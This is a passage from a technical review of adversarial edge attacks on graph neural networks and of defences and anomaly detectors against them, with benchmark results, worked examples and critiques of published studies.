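With five changes, the attacks reached success rates of around 70% on Cora and Citeseer, and somewhat lower rates on Pubmed. Nettack was the strongest attack in 36 of the 48 comparisons with two to five changes on the three citation networks. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, did better than Nettack against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but not against other types of network.

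The following averages cover all seven attacks on the citation networks. RUNG's figures leave out Pubmed, where it exceeded the benchmark's computing limits.

| Model under attack | Wrong after one change | Wrong after five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four undefended models | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| RobustGCN | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| GRAND | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 45.2% |
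| RUNG | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

RobustGCN, which gives less weight to uncertain nodes, did no better than the undefended models. Before training, GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes that have too few words in common. Like GNNGuard, it compares linked nodes, but it prevented far fewer errors. GNNGuard still failed on about one target in six after five changes, three times its failure rate after one change.

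These rates don't reflect how many nodes a defence mislabels on the clean graph, because the targets are all nodes that the model under attack already labels correctly. Edge attacks would never succeed against a network that ignored edges, even though it would label far fewer papers correctly. On Chameleon, a graph whose linked nodes tend to differ, GNNGuard removed every edge, and every attack then had a success rate of zero.

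### Why the choice of targets matters

Many studies copied the 2018 method of picking targets, which takes ten nodes with high margins, ten with low margins and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this method ignores degree. Most nodes in a citation network have few links, so the sample contains few high-degree nodes. Their 50 targets therefore include the ten correctly labelled nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest, plus ten with high margins, ten with low margins and ten chosen at random.

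The high-degree nodes were much harder to attack. In the poisoning tests on the citation networks, their misclassification rates ranged from 0.05 to 0.28 with no defence, while low-degree and low-margin nodes remained vulnerable. Attacks that changed features instead of edges also succeeded far less often on high-degree targets (11.9%) than on low-degree ones (94.9%).

This pattern is expected from the averaging arithmetic. In the one-step example, adding five false edges lowers the margin from 1 to −0.25 for a target with two neighbours of its own class, but only to 0.62 for a target with twenty.

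In the 2018 experiments by Zügner and colleagues, Nettack succeeded on nodes of every degree, but its budget grew with the target's degree. It could make 102 changes around a node with 100 links, compared with at most five in the benchmark. After the attacks, the GCN correctly labelled only 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than 100. High-degree nodes can therefore be attacked successfully, but this takes more changes, so their safety in practice depends on how many links an attacker can create.

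Ngo and colleagues conclude that the usual evaluations overstate both the strength of attacks and the fragility of graph networks, especially since many real networks have far more edges per node than Cora. This is reasonable when the attacker can change only a few edges. However, their own average success rate also depends on which targets they chose. The ten highest-degree nodes make up a fifth of their sample but only about 0.5% of Cora's test nodes. So the 29.6% success rate for Nettack is useful for comparing attacks, but it isn't the chance that an attacker could change the label of a randomly chosen paper.

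### Graphs without homophily

The benchmark includes two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, whose nodes are Wikipedia pages and whose edges are links between them. On these graphs, the ranking of the attacks changed completely. In the evasion setting, with one edge change, PR-BCD misled the GCN on 69.9% of Squirrel targets and 58.0% of Chameleon targets, and FGA did so on 62.4% of targets in each graph. Nettack succeeded on only 1.9% and 3.1%, respectively. GOttack, which relies on the same kind of edge score as Nettack, also did worse than the other published attacks. This suggests that the edge score causes the poor results, though the comparison doesn't test that directly.

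Across all attacks and undefended models, one change caused errors on an average of 34.0% of targets in the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% in the citation networks. With five changes, the average was higher in the citation networks, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% in the heterophilous graphs.

Degree alone cannot explain these results, because nodes in Squirrel have dozens of links on average and one more neighbour should barely change the mean. A possible explanation is that their neighbours already belong to several classes, so the target starts closer to a wrong label. In the one-step example, a target with twenty neighbours, ten from each class, has a margin of 0.05, and a single false edge reduces it to zero.

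With one edge change in evasion, the lowest average failure rate on these graphs was 1.5%, for RUNG, which uses an averaging rule designed to resist outlying neighbours. GRAND, which randomly drops nodes during training, came next at 3.3%, but it did better than RUNG in poisoning, at 7.2% against 13.0%. No single attack succeeded on more than 3% of RUNG's targets in evasion, but FGA reached 20.5% on Squirrel in poisoning. Ngo and colleagues interpret such low rates inconsistently. In their main text they credit RUNG with the best defence on heterophilous graphs, but in their appendix they treat the same drop in attack success as a sign that RUNG copes badly without homophily. Attack success alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because a model can resist edge changes simply by making little use of edges.

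### A larger graph

OGB-arXiv is a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers, about 60 times as many as Cora. Only three of the seven attacks finished all their tests on it within the 120-hour limit. FGA needs the full adjacency matrix in memory, which would take more than 100 gigabytes, and PGD ran into the same problem. Nettack fitted in memory but took about 21 minutes per target to choose one edge, whereas SGA took about half a second after training its surrogate.

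The table shows how often the GCN mislabelled its targets in the evasion setting. Poisoning gave almost the same results.

| Attack | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| L¹D-RND | 16.0% | 30.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |

Nearly all the successful attacks needed no more than three edge changes. Many of the targets that survive three changes probably have high degrees or margins, so two more changes make little difference. These figures are less certain than those for the small graphs because they come from a single data split and 150 attacks each.

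PR-BCD was designed for large graphs, but with five edge changes it did barely better than the naive baseline against the GCN. Against GraphSAGE, a network that keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features, the baseline beat PR-BCD whenever more than one change was allowed. SGA was much stronger than both, succeeding against GraphSAGE 40.7% of the time with one change and 71.3% with five.

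### The naive baseline and attacks fitted to a defence

L¹D-RND was the weakest attack on undefended models in the citation networks but did surprisingly well against defences. On these graphs, it had the highest success rate of the seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons and 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons. Against GRAND, it had the highest rate in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt how much attacks have gained from being more elaborate. It also affects how far one can trust the defences. An optimised attack looks for edges that fool its surrogate model, and a defence may block exactly those edges while remaining open to others. If an attack that optimises nothing does better, the low success rate of the optimised attacks is weak evidence of how often the strongest possible attack would succeed.

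The benchmark leaves out attacks tailored to how each defence works. Ngo and colleagues chose a setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. They did run a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and it differed only marginally from the version with a fixed surrogate. The direct version, however, follows the defended model's gradients and isn't designed around its weak point. An attacker who knew that GNNGuard compares linked nodes could, for example, consider only partners that resemble the target. The 6.8% for Nettack on Cora is therefore the failure rate against an attacker who doesn't know about GNNGuard, and a better-informed attacker might do considerably more damage.

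### Features from language models

In most of these tests, a paper's features are the words it contains. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (March 2026), Ma, Wang and Yan tested whether features from language models make a graph network harder to mislead. They combined eight ways of producing such features with three networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) and poisoned the graphs with Nettack, SGA and a third targeted attack, NAG-R. Every target had more than ten links, and the attacker could make one or five changes around it.

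The table shows the GCN's accuracy on the targets before and after Nettack made five changes. TAPE, one of the most robust of the eight methods, uses GPT-3.5 to suggest a label for each text and explain the label, then uses a smaller language model to turn the text and the explanation into features. The last two graphs are samples, one from an Amazon network of products that customers buy together and the other from a citation network of papers published since 2023.

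| Graph | Word features, clean | Word features, attacked | TAPE, clean | TAPE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.5% | 58.2% | 83.1% | 65.4% |
| Pubmed | 89.5% | 70.9% | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| Amazon products | 84.7% | 75.1% | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| Papers since 2023 | 68.5% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 67.3% |

The better features reduced the damage on all four graphs, most clearly on Pubmed. The recent papers are a useful check because GPT-3.5, whose training data ends before 2023, is unlikely to have seen them. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to features that separate the classes more clearly, so that a node's own text still indicates the right label after the attack has distorted its neighbourhood. They base this on a correlation on Pubmed, where the methods whose features separated the classes best were also among the most robust.

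However, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large brought almost no improvement on Cora, where the GCN's relative loss of accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.0% for word features. On the recent papers, SGA was far more damaging than Nettack. It cut the GCN's accuracy from 68.5% to 24.8% with word features and from 76.9% to 37.4% with TAPE. Features from LLaMA-2, a large language model, gave no protection against SGA on these papers, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 24.5%.

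These losses are larger than the averaging example suggests. In that example, a target with eleven neighbours of its own class would keep a clearly positive margin after five false edges, yet the GCN with word features lost almost a third of its accuracy on such targets in Cora. Real neighbourhoods contain a mixture of classes, and an attacker can connect the target to the nodes with the most influence.

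Ma and colleagues found a smaller benefit against whole-graph poisoning. When Mettack changed 20% of Pubmed's edges, the GCN's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 74.1% with word features and from 93.1% to 84.9% with TAPE. The researchers trained all the models on the same poisoned graphs, so their results, like the benchmark's, do not cover an attacker who tailors the edge changes to a particular model's features.

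GraphSAGE was generally the most robust of the three networks. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because it preserves a node's own features when it combines them with those of the neighbours. In the benchmark, GraphSAGE was also the undefended model that best withstood Nettack on the citation networks. Averaged over budgets of one to five, Nettack's poisoning attacks succeeded on 48.0% of targets for GraphSAGE, compared with between 53.4% and 57.4% for the other undefended models. But against SGA on OGB-arXiv, GraphSAGE made more errors than the GCN at every budget.

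## Why graph autoencoder detectors miss attacked nodes

Researchers were already building methods for finding unusual nodes when the first attacks on GCNs appeared, so these methods were an obvious thing to try on attacked graphs. One of the best known uses a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph into a few numbers per node and then rebuilds the graph from them. The detector scores each node by its reconstruction error, on the assumption that the network learns common patterns best and therefore rebuilds unusual nodes badly. In tests from 2019 and 2022, it ranked Nettack's targets on the Cora citation graph hardly better than chance, even though a paper that an attacker has linked to four unrelated papers should be unusual in this sense.

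### How the detector scores a node

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the detector as DOMINANT. Later papers often call it GAE, for graph autoencoder, but an older model by Kipf and Welling that reconstructs only the edges has the same name.

DOMINANT consists of an encoder and two decoders. The encoder is a GCN with three layers, which turns the features of each node i and its surroundings into a short list of numbers z_i, the node's representation. The first decoder uses the representations to estimate how likely each pair of nodes is to share an edge:

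P_ij = sigmoid( z_i · z_j ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The inner product z_i · z_j multiplies the matching entries of the two nodes' representations and adds up the results. It is large when the representations are similar, so this decoder predicts edges between similar nodes, which builds an assumption of homophily into the detector. The second decoder rebuilds the features with one more GCN layer, Q = ReLU(Â Z W), which averages over neighbours again.

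Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

(1 − α) ‖A − P‖² + α ‖X − Q‖²,

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared differences over all entries, and α sets how much the features count relative to the edges. Training uses no labels and covers every node, including any attacked ones. The detector then ranks the nodes by

score(i) = (1 − α) ‖a_i − p_i‖ + α ‖x_i − q_i‖,

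where a_i, p_i, x_i and q_i are node i's rows in A, P, X and Q. Without the square, the double bars mean the square root of the summed squares.

The maintained version of *DOMINANT* in the open-source library PyGOD gives the two errors equal weight by default. The method is still a common baseline, and *LLM-Powered Text-Attributed Graph Anomaly Detection via Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) lists it among the standard detectors that need no labels.

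### How averaging can hide a false edge

The usual suspicion is that the detector misses attacked nodes because its encoder averages over the altered edges. This averaging makes the representations of the target and its false neighbour more alike, so the decoder assigns a higher probability to the edge between them.

The earlier two-class example, with an A target and two A neighbours, shows the effect. Suppose the neighbours are linked only to A nodes, and the attacker links the target to a B node with three B neighbours. If the encoder is the same plain average, the target's representation moves from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25), and the B node's from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.8).

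The loss of an existing edge is −ln P_ij, the cross-entropy that many graph autoencoders minimise. If the encoder ignored the false edge, that edge would have an inner product of 0, a P of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A true edge between the target and an A neighbour would have an inner product of 1 and a loss of 0.31. But the encoder averages over the false edge, which raises that edge's inner product to 0.35 and lowers its loss to 0.53. The true edge's loss rises to 0.39 because the target no longer looks entirely like an A node. The gap between the two losses shrinks from 0.38 to 0.15. With DOMINANT's squared error, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.07.

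Each further B node, again with three B neighbours of its own, narrows the gap:

| B edges inserted | Target's representation | Loss of a false edge | Loss of a true edge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ignored by the encoder | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.43, 0.57) | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.04 |

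In this example, four false edges flip the label, and with them in the graph, the decoder assigns higher probabilities to the false edges than to the true ones.

However, the detector scores nodes, and it adds up a node's error over all its edges. With four false edges and two true ones, the target's existing edges have a total loss of 2.84. An ordinary node whose neighbours all share its class has a loss of 0.31 per edge, so one with nine edges has almost the same total (2.82). If the encoder had ignored the false edges, the target's total would have been 3.40, close to that of an ordinary node with eleven edges. Averaging therefore lowers the target's score, but the larger problem in this example is that the score grows with the number of edges, whether or not they are false.

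Averaging can also help the detector, because it makes the target's features harder to rebuild. Suppose the rebuilt features are simply the averaged ones. The target has features (1, 0), and after one B edge the detector rebuilds them as (0.75, 0.25), which raises the error from 0 to 0.35. With four B edges the error is 0.81. The B node's features also have an error of 0.28, although a B node counts as normal in a targeted attack. The example gives reasons to expect a weak edge score, but it doesn't show how well the edge and feature errors would work together on a real graph with trained weights.

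### Scores on attacked nodes

Two studies tested the detector on attacked nodes, alongside Amen and Radar, two older anomaly detectors that also use node attributes. Amen checks how well the attributes in a node's immediate neighbourhood agree with the connections there. Radar models how attributes relate to connections and flags the nodes with the largest residuals.

Ioannidis, Berberidis and Giannakis (2019), in *GraphSAC*, compared all three detectors with their own, which predicts labels from random samples of nodes. They used the attack set-up of Zügner and colleagues but changed only edges, and attacked ten targets per graph. Xu and colleagues used the three as baselines for DETECTA, their method based on disagreement among a node's neighbours. They attacked 40 targets per graph, with a budget equal to the target's degree. The table gives the AUCs for Nettack. Where both studies used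 the same graph, the 2019 figure comes first.

| Graph | Autoencoder | Amen | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2019 / 2022) | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Citeseer (2019 / 2022) | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Pubmed (2019 / 2022) | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.44 / 0.48 |
| Polblogs (2019) | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Cora-ML (2022) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The agreement between the two studies is reassuring because ten targets are very few. Moving one target from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.1, and the 2019 table gives no margins of error. Yet on the three graphs the studies share, their corresponding figures differ by at most about 0.05. In both studies, the autoencoder came last on Cora and Citeseer and first on Pubmed.

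Ioannidis and colleagues write that one detector is "maximally affected" by the attacks because it relies on a deep graph autoencoder. Their results support a narrower claim. Among the three attribute-based detectors, the autoencoder had the lowest AUC on Citeseer, Polblogs and Cora, but the highest on Pubmed. Several baselines that use only the connections did worse than the autoencoder on Citeseer, although one beat it on Cora and another on Polblogs, each with an AUC of 0.61.

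A low AUC also doesn't show that the attack had a large effect. Showing that an attack damages one detector more than another would require comparing each detector's performance with and without the damage, for instance by training it once on the clean graph and once on the attacked one. Ioannidis and colleagues report only the scores under attack. The three detectors also seem to have received class labels as node attributes, since the paper describes the simpler baselines as the ones that ignore nodal labels. That would explain how the detectors could run on Polblogs, which has no features, but a detector that rebuilds a handful of labels may behave differently from one that rebuilds 1,433 words.

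Xu and colleagues tested two more targeted attacks and two whole-graph attacks, giving the latter a budget of 5% of all edges. These are means over their four graphs, calculated from the individual results:

| Attack | Autoencoder | Amen | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| FGA | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| **All targeted attacks** | **0.61** | **0.73** | **0.69** |
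| DICE | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Mettack | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Both whole-graph attacks** | **0.66** | **0.45** | **0.53** |

(The paper prints an overall average of 0.618 for the autoencoder, but its twenty individual results average 0.629. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

The autoencoder had the lowest AUC of the three older detectors in nine of the twelve combinations of targeted attack and graph, but the highest in all eight combinations of whole-graph attack and graph. Its AUC stays between about 0.5 and 0.76 whatever the attack, while Amen's ranges from 0.84 for IG-JSMA on Cora to 0.23 for Mettack on Cora-ML. An AUC of 0.23 means that Amen usually ranked the attacked nodes as more normal than the others. Reversing Amen's ranking would have detected Mettack slightly better than the autoencoder did, but a defender could not know in advance to reverse it.

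These attacks are not designed to evade any of the three detectors, whereas some others, such as *BinarizedAttack* (2021), change edges to lower the anomaly scores of chosen nodes.

### Other explanations for the weak scores

Xu and colleagues say Amen, Radar and the autoencoder did poorly because they are general anomaly detectors that weren't designed for attacks on graph networks. That is true of all three, so it can't explain why the autoencoder did worse than Amen and Radar on targeted attacks.

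A more specific explanation is the size of the adjacency matrix. A Cora paper with four links has about 2,480 absent edges, and the autoencoder has to rebuild each of them as a zero. If it rebuilds them all as 0.10, they add 24.8 to the paper's squared error. Four false edges that are also rebuilt as 0.10 add another 3.2. But if a normal paper's absent edges are rebuilt as 0.11 instead of 0.10, its error rises by 5.2. A slight difference in how well the network rebuilds absent edges can therefore change the error more than an attack does. *AnomalyDAE* (2020), one of DOMINANT's successors, gives errors on existing edges more weight than errors on absent ones, which should reduce this problem. However, this weighting would not separate false edges from true ones, and it would make the score depend more on the number of links.

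The feature half of the score has a similar weakness. If the features are plain word indicators and the decoder recovers none of a paper's words, a paper with thirty words has an error of about 5.5 and one with ten words has an error of about 3.2, whether or not either was attacked. Papers on the same topic share only a few words, so even a normal neighbourhood gives the decoder limited help in reconstructing a particular paper's words.

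Detectors may also miss attacked nodes because the edge decoder judges what is normal from individual links. *GAD-NR* (2023) argues that an autoencoder trained to rebuild direct links detects clustered anomalies well but struggles with other kinds. Rebuilding links pushes connected nodes towards similar representations, and a target with a few false neighbours scattered across the graph does not form a cluster. *GAD-NR* therefore rebuilds each node's whole neighbourhood, including the neighbours' features, instead of testing links one by one. This looks better suited to attacked nodes, whose neighbours have an unusual mix of features.

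The detectors' settings may also matter, because Xu and colleagues ran every baseline with the default settings from its original paper, and Ding and colleagues had developed theirs for a different kind of anomaly. But a defender could not choose α or the number of layers by AUC without a graph where the attacked nodes are already known.

Another result suggests that the detector's difficulties are not specific to altered edges. Ioannidis and colleagues also gave all the nodes of a connected cluster a wrong label and left the edges alone. The autoencoder then scored 0.50 on Citeseer, 0.30 on Polblogs, 0.58 on Cora and 0.95 on Pubmed. The mean is 0.58, the same as its mean on the attacked graphs, and Pubmed is again the exception. The detector can therefore fail as badly on these graphs when nobody has changed an edge. The encoder's averaging may cause trouble here too, because a node whose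 neighbours all carry the same wrong label is easy to rebuild from them.

### Evidence from planted anomalies

The suspicion about averaging combines two mechanisms. First, a false neighbour enters the average whenever the encoder computes a representation, even if the weights were learned on a clean graph. Second, training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors of all nodes, so the network learns to rebuild the unusual ones too. The small example shows only the first mechanism because it has no trained weights. Researchers have tested each mechanism separately, but on ordinary anomalies rather than attacked nodes.

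*ADA-GAD* (2023) tested how anomalies in the training graph affect detection by training the autoencoder on a graph with all the injected anomalies, one with half of them, and a clean one. The fewer anomalies the training graph contained, the better the detector worked. *ADA-GAD* calls this problem "Anomaly Overfitting". Real graphs are sparse, and a powerful network can fit the features of anomalous nodes so closely that their reconstruction errors become small.

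A defender can't train on a clean graph, so *ADA-GAD* first reduces the level of anomalies in the graph and trains the autoencoder on the result. It then retrains only the decoder for detection. The method also addresses the "Homophily Trap", in which an anomaly pulls the rebuilt features of neighbouring normal nodes towards its own. This raises their errors, so they rank as more anomalous than they should, like the B node in the example.

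*Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) tested the effect of averaging by comparing an autoencoder built on a GCN with one that processes each node's features without using those of its neighbours. The two performed very similarly at finding outliers. In further tests, averaging over neighbours sometimes made detection worse. The paper suggests that this happens because averaging spreads the outliers' features through the graph, and because repeated averaging makes all representations so similar that the network can express very little.

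If averaging were the main reason autoencoders miss unusual nodes, removing it should have clearly improved detection. The near tie in the first comparison is evidence against this, at least for outliers. However, averaging could also have harmed one part of the score and helped another, as in the example, where it makes false edges easier to rebuild and the target's features harder.

More recent work still treats averaging as a problem. *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2025) weights an anomaly's edges differently depending on whether they lead to similar or dissimilar nodes, so that fewer misleading features enter the average. It also links distant nodes whose surroundings have a similar shape, because anomalies tend to resemble one another in this respect. For targeted attacks, the weighting seems more useful than the added links.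 Down-weighting edges to dissimilar nodes would bring the target's representation back towards its own class, much like the first row of the table above. The added links may not connect two attacked papers in different parts of Cora, because their surroundings need not have the same shape.

Attacked nodes differ from planted anomalies in ways that could change these results. Experimenters usually plant anomalies by turning small groups of nodes into cliques, in which every node links to every other, and by giving other nodes the features of very different nodes. A clique member gains many links, and a node with swapped features no longer resembles its neighbours. An attacked paper, however, keeps its own words and most or all of its true links, and gains only a few false ones.

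Two studies have measured the autoencoder's weakness against targeted attacks, and their results agree closely, but none of these experiments isolates the cause. Doing so would require testing attacked nodes while varying one thing at a time. An experiment could train the autoencoder on the clean graph and score the attacked one, replace the GCN encoder with one that doesn't average over neighbors, or leave each edge out of the average when testing whether the decoder predicts it.

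Link prediction results give some indirect reason to think that leaving edges out would help. In link prediction, some edges are hidden before training, and the model is tested on whether it ranks them above pairs of nodes that have no edge. *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.906 for an ordinary graph autoencoder on Cora. A similar architecture can thus separate true edges from absent ones well when the encoder hasn't seen them, yet DOMINANT scores only 0.50 to 0.53 on Nettack's targets in the same graph. The comparison is loose because link prediction ranks edges, while the detector ranks nodes. Link prediction also uses random absent pairs, while Nettack selects its pairs carefully.

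### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes while it learns, in the hope that it becomes less sensitive to them. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to graph autoencoders by minimising

L + λ × KL( P(Z | A′, X′) ‖ P(Z | A, X) ).

L is the ordinary reconstruction loss for the edges. A′ and X′ are the edges and features after small changes chosen to make L as large as possible, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far those changes move the representations Z. The second term therefore penalises an encoder whose representations shift a lot when its input changes slightly. Its weight, λ, was 4 in the link-prediction tests.

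If this worked perfectly in the small example, the false edge would hardly move the target from (1, 0), and the gap between false and true edges would stay close to 0.38.

The training improved the autoencoders on ordinary tasks. In link prediction, the AUC rose from 0.906 to 0.930 on Cora and from 0.880 to 0.925 on Citeseer, but only from 0.968 to 0.972 on Pubmed. When Huang and colleagues grouped Cora's papers into topics without using labels, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. They also report better anomaly detection on three other networks, BlogCatalog, ACM and Flickr. Those tests followed Ding and colleagues' set-up, which uses planted anomalies, so the improvement is little evidence of better detection of nodes attacked through their edges.

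The form of the training gives further grounds for doubt. Huang and colleagues change edges by multiplying each entry of the adjacency matrix by a weight:

A′ = A ⊙ M.

An absent edge has an entry of 0 in the adjacency matrix, and multiplying 0 by any weight still gives 0. The training can therefore strengthen or weaken existing edges but cannot insert new ones, and most of the changes that Nettack, FGA and Mettack make are insertions. Huang and colleagues leave adding and dropping edges to future work. They also found that their results depended more on changes to the features than on changes to the edges.

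Poisoning creates a second difficulty. The penalty keeps the representations close to those computed from the defender's graph, which already contains the false edges if the attack came before training. In the example, the penalty would hold the target near (0.75, 0.25) instead of (1, 0). The method may still help if the penalty makes the encoder rely less on any single edge, but only a test on attacked nodes could show whether it does.

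*DeNoise* (2025) goes further in allowing for contaminated training data. It trains an encoder together with structure and feature decoders in an adversarial game, then uses the graphs it classifies as normal to suppress the influence of anomalies on the representations. It improved detection on eight datasets at various levels of contamination. But it detects whole anomalous graphs in a collection, so it has many normal graphs to learn from, whereas a defender of Cora has only the poisoned graph.

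### Autoencoders and clean references in 2025 and 2026

*AC2L-GAD* (January 2026) covers graph autoencoder detectors including DOMINANT, AnomalyDAE, ADA-GAD and GAD-NR, and concludes that they are still sensitive to noise and often fail to generalise across types of anomaly.

Recent work nevertheless uses reconstruction error to defend against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker attaches a small pattern, the trigger, to some training nodes so that the network learns to give a chosen label to any node that carries it. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (May 2026) trains a reconstruction model with a two-layer GCN encoder on the backdoored graph and marks a fixed percentage of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. The model reconstructs more than DOMINANT does, with separate objectives for each node's features, the context of its neighbourhood, and the match between the two. The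 third objective is directly relevant to edge attacks because a false neighbour disturbs that match. The method still assumes that clean nodes dominate the graph and behave consistently. It also targets backdoors, which often repeat a trigger at many nodes, whereas Nettack chooses different edges for each target.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (February 2025) warns that if a graph contains many identical triggers, an autoencoder may learn to reconstruct them well, and their errors will then be small. The method therefore excludes suspiciously similar nodes first, then uses reconstruction errors only to select a small set of nodes that are very likely clean. This is easier than finding every attacked node, so a noisy score can still be good enough. With only 40 targets among Cora's papers, even a random selection would be more than 98% clean.

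Detection looks much easier when the defender has clean examples to compare with. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (July 2026) studies models that are trained once and then applied to many graphs. It measures how far a new input's representation lies from those of clean inputs, adjusting for how much the clean representations vary in each direction. The AUC was 1.00 for the representations from GraphAny and GFT, but only 0.66 for the text-based representation from ZeroG. ZeroG's representation varies about equally in all directions. The two with perfect scores have few dimensions, so an attack has less room to move an input without leaving the region that clean inputs occupy.

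This test has an advantage over DOMINANT because its reference for what is normal contains no attacked inputs. The ZeroG result shows that a clean reference is not enough, because the representation must also make the attack visible. A defender with a single poisoned citation graph has no clean reference and must look for evidence of the attack in the graph itself, such as neighbours that indicate different labels for the same node.

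## Detecting attacked nodes by disagreement among their neighbours

A direct attack usually leaves the target's neighbours divided between classes. The target keeps most or all of its true neighbours, which tend to share its class, and gains false neighbours from other classes. In the earlier two-class example, two A nodes pull the target towards label A while four inserted B nodes pull it towards B. A detector can therefore measure how much each node's neighbours disagree and rank the nodes from most to least disagreement.

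This approach doesn't need a clean copy of the graph or the target's correct label. It can also find targets whose predicted label the attacker failed to change, because the false neighbours are there either way. The main tests compare the class probabilities that a network predicts for the neighbours, so they can run on Polblogs, whose nodes have no words to compare.

### The two scores of 2019

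Zhang and colleagues proposed the first of these tests in 2019. They compare class probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ over classes c of p(c) ln( p(c) / q(c) ),

which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the classes that p favours. Let p_i be the GCN's class probabilities for node i, and let n be the number of its neighbours. The two scores are

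prox1(i) = (1/n) × Σ over neighbours j of D(p_i ‖ p_j)

prox2(i) = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ over pairs of neighbours j, k of D(p_j ‖ p_k).

The first is the average divergence between the node and its neighbours. The second is the average divergence between pairs of its neighbours, counting each pair in both directions. The names come from research on node embeddings, where first-order proximity is the similarity of two linked nodes and second-order proximity is the similarity of two nodes that share a neighbour.

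Suppose an attacked node has probabilities (0.4, 0.6) for classes A and B. Two of its neighbours have (0.9, 0.1) and two have (0.1, 0.9). The node's divergence is 0.75 from each A neighbour and 0.31 from each B neighbour, so prox1, the mean, is 0.53. Prox2 is the mean divergence over the twelve ordered pairs of neighbours. Four pairs join neighbours of the same kind and have a divergence of 0. The other eight join an A neighbour to a B neighbour and have a divergence of 1.76, so prox2 is 8 × 1.76 / 12, or 1.17.

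The next table gives the scores for other neighbourhoods, using the same two kinds of neighbour.

| Neighbours | Probabilities of the node | prox1 | prox2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A (no attack) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 A and 2 B | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.53 | 1.17 |
| 2 A and 4 B | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| 20 A and 2 B | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 B (both A neighbours deleted) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.04 | 0 |

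Two false edges are hard to detect among twenty true ones, but they are also unlikely to change the node's label. The case in the last row is more worrying. If an attacker deletes both of a target's true neighbours and inserts two false ones, which the budget of Zügner and colleagues allows, the new neighbours agree with each other and prox2 falls to zero. The only remaining conflict is between the neighbours and the target's own words. Fortunately for these tests, the common attacks mostly insert edges.

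In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, prox2 detected Nettack's targets better than prox1, and the example suggests why. The GCN averages the two groups of neighbours to predict the target's label, so the target tends to lie between them. A target at (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of only 0.51 from either group, less than a third of the 1.76 between the groups. These smaller divergences don't affect prox2, which compares the neighbours only with each other.

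Both scores can also be high for normal nodes. A paper that applies methods from one field to problems in another may cite two papers from each, which would give it the same prox2 as the attacked node in the second row. A paper with a single link has no pairs of neighbours, so the formula for prox2 divides by zero.

### Setting the threshold

To decide which scores are suspicious, Zhang and colleagues take the logarithms of the scores of nodes that nobody has attacked and fit a normal curve to them. If the curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the threshold on the original scale is

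τ = exp( μ + zσ ),

where z depends on the share of normal nodes that the defender is willing to flag. It is 1.04 for a false-positive rate of 15% and 1.64 for 5%.

For example, suppose the logarithm of prox2 has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.2 among normal nodes. The threshold is then 0.47 for a false positive rate of 15% and 0.97 for a rate of 5%. Prox2 is above both thresholds for the node with two neighbours of each kind, above only the first for the node with two A and four B neighbours, and below both for the node with twenty A neighbours.

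The test flags a node if either score exceeds its own threshold, which can raise the false-positive rate. If each threshold alone flags 5% of normal nodes, the combined rate can be anywhere between 5% and 10%, depending on how many normal nodes exceed both thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues justify the thresholds with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes the most powerful test for a given false-positive rate. The lemma applies to the ratio of an observation's likelihood under an attack to its likelihood without one. Their test models only the scores of normal nodes, so it controls the false-positive rate if the normal curve fits well, but it isn't guaranteed to catch as many targets as possible.

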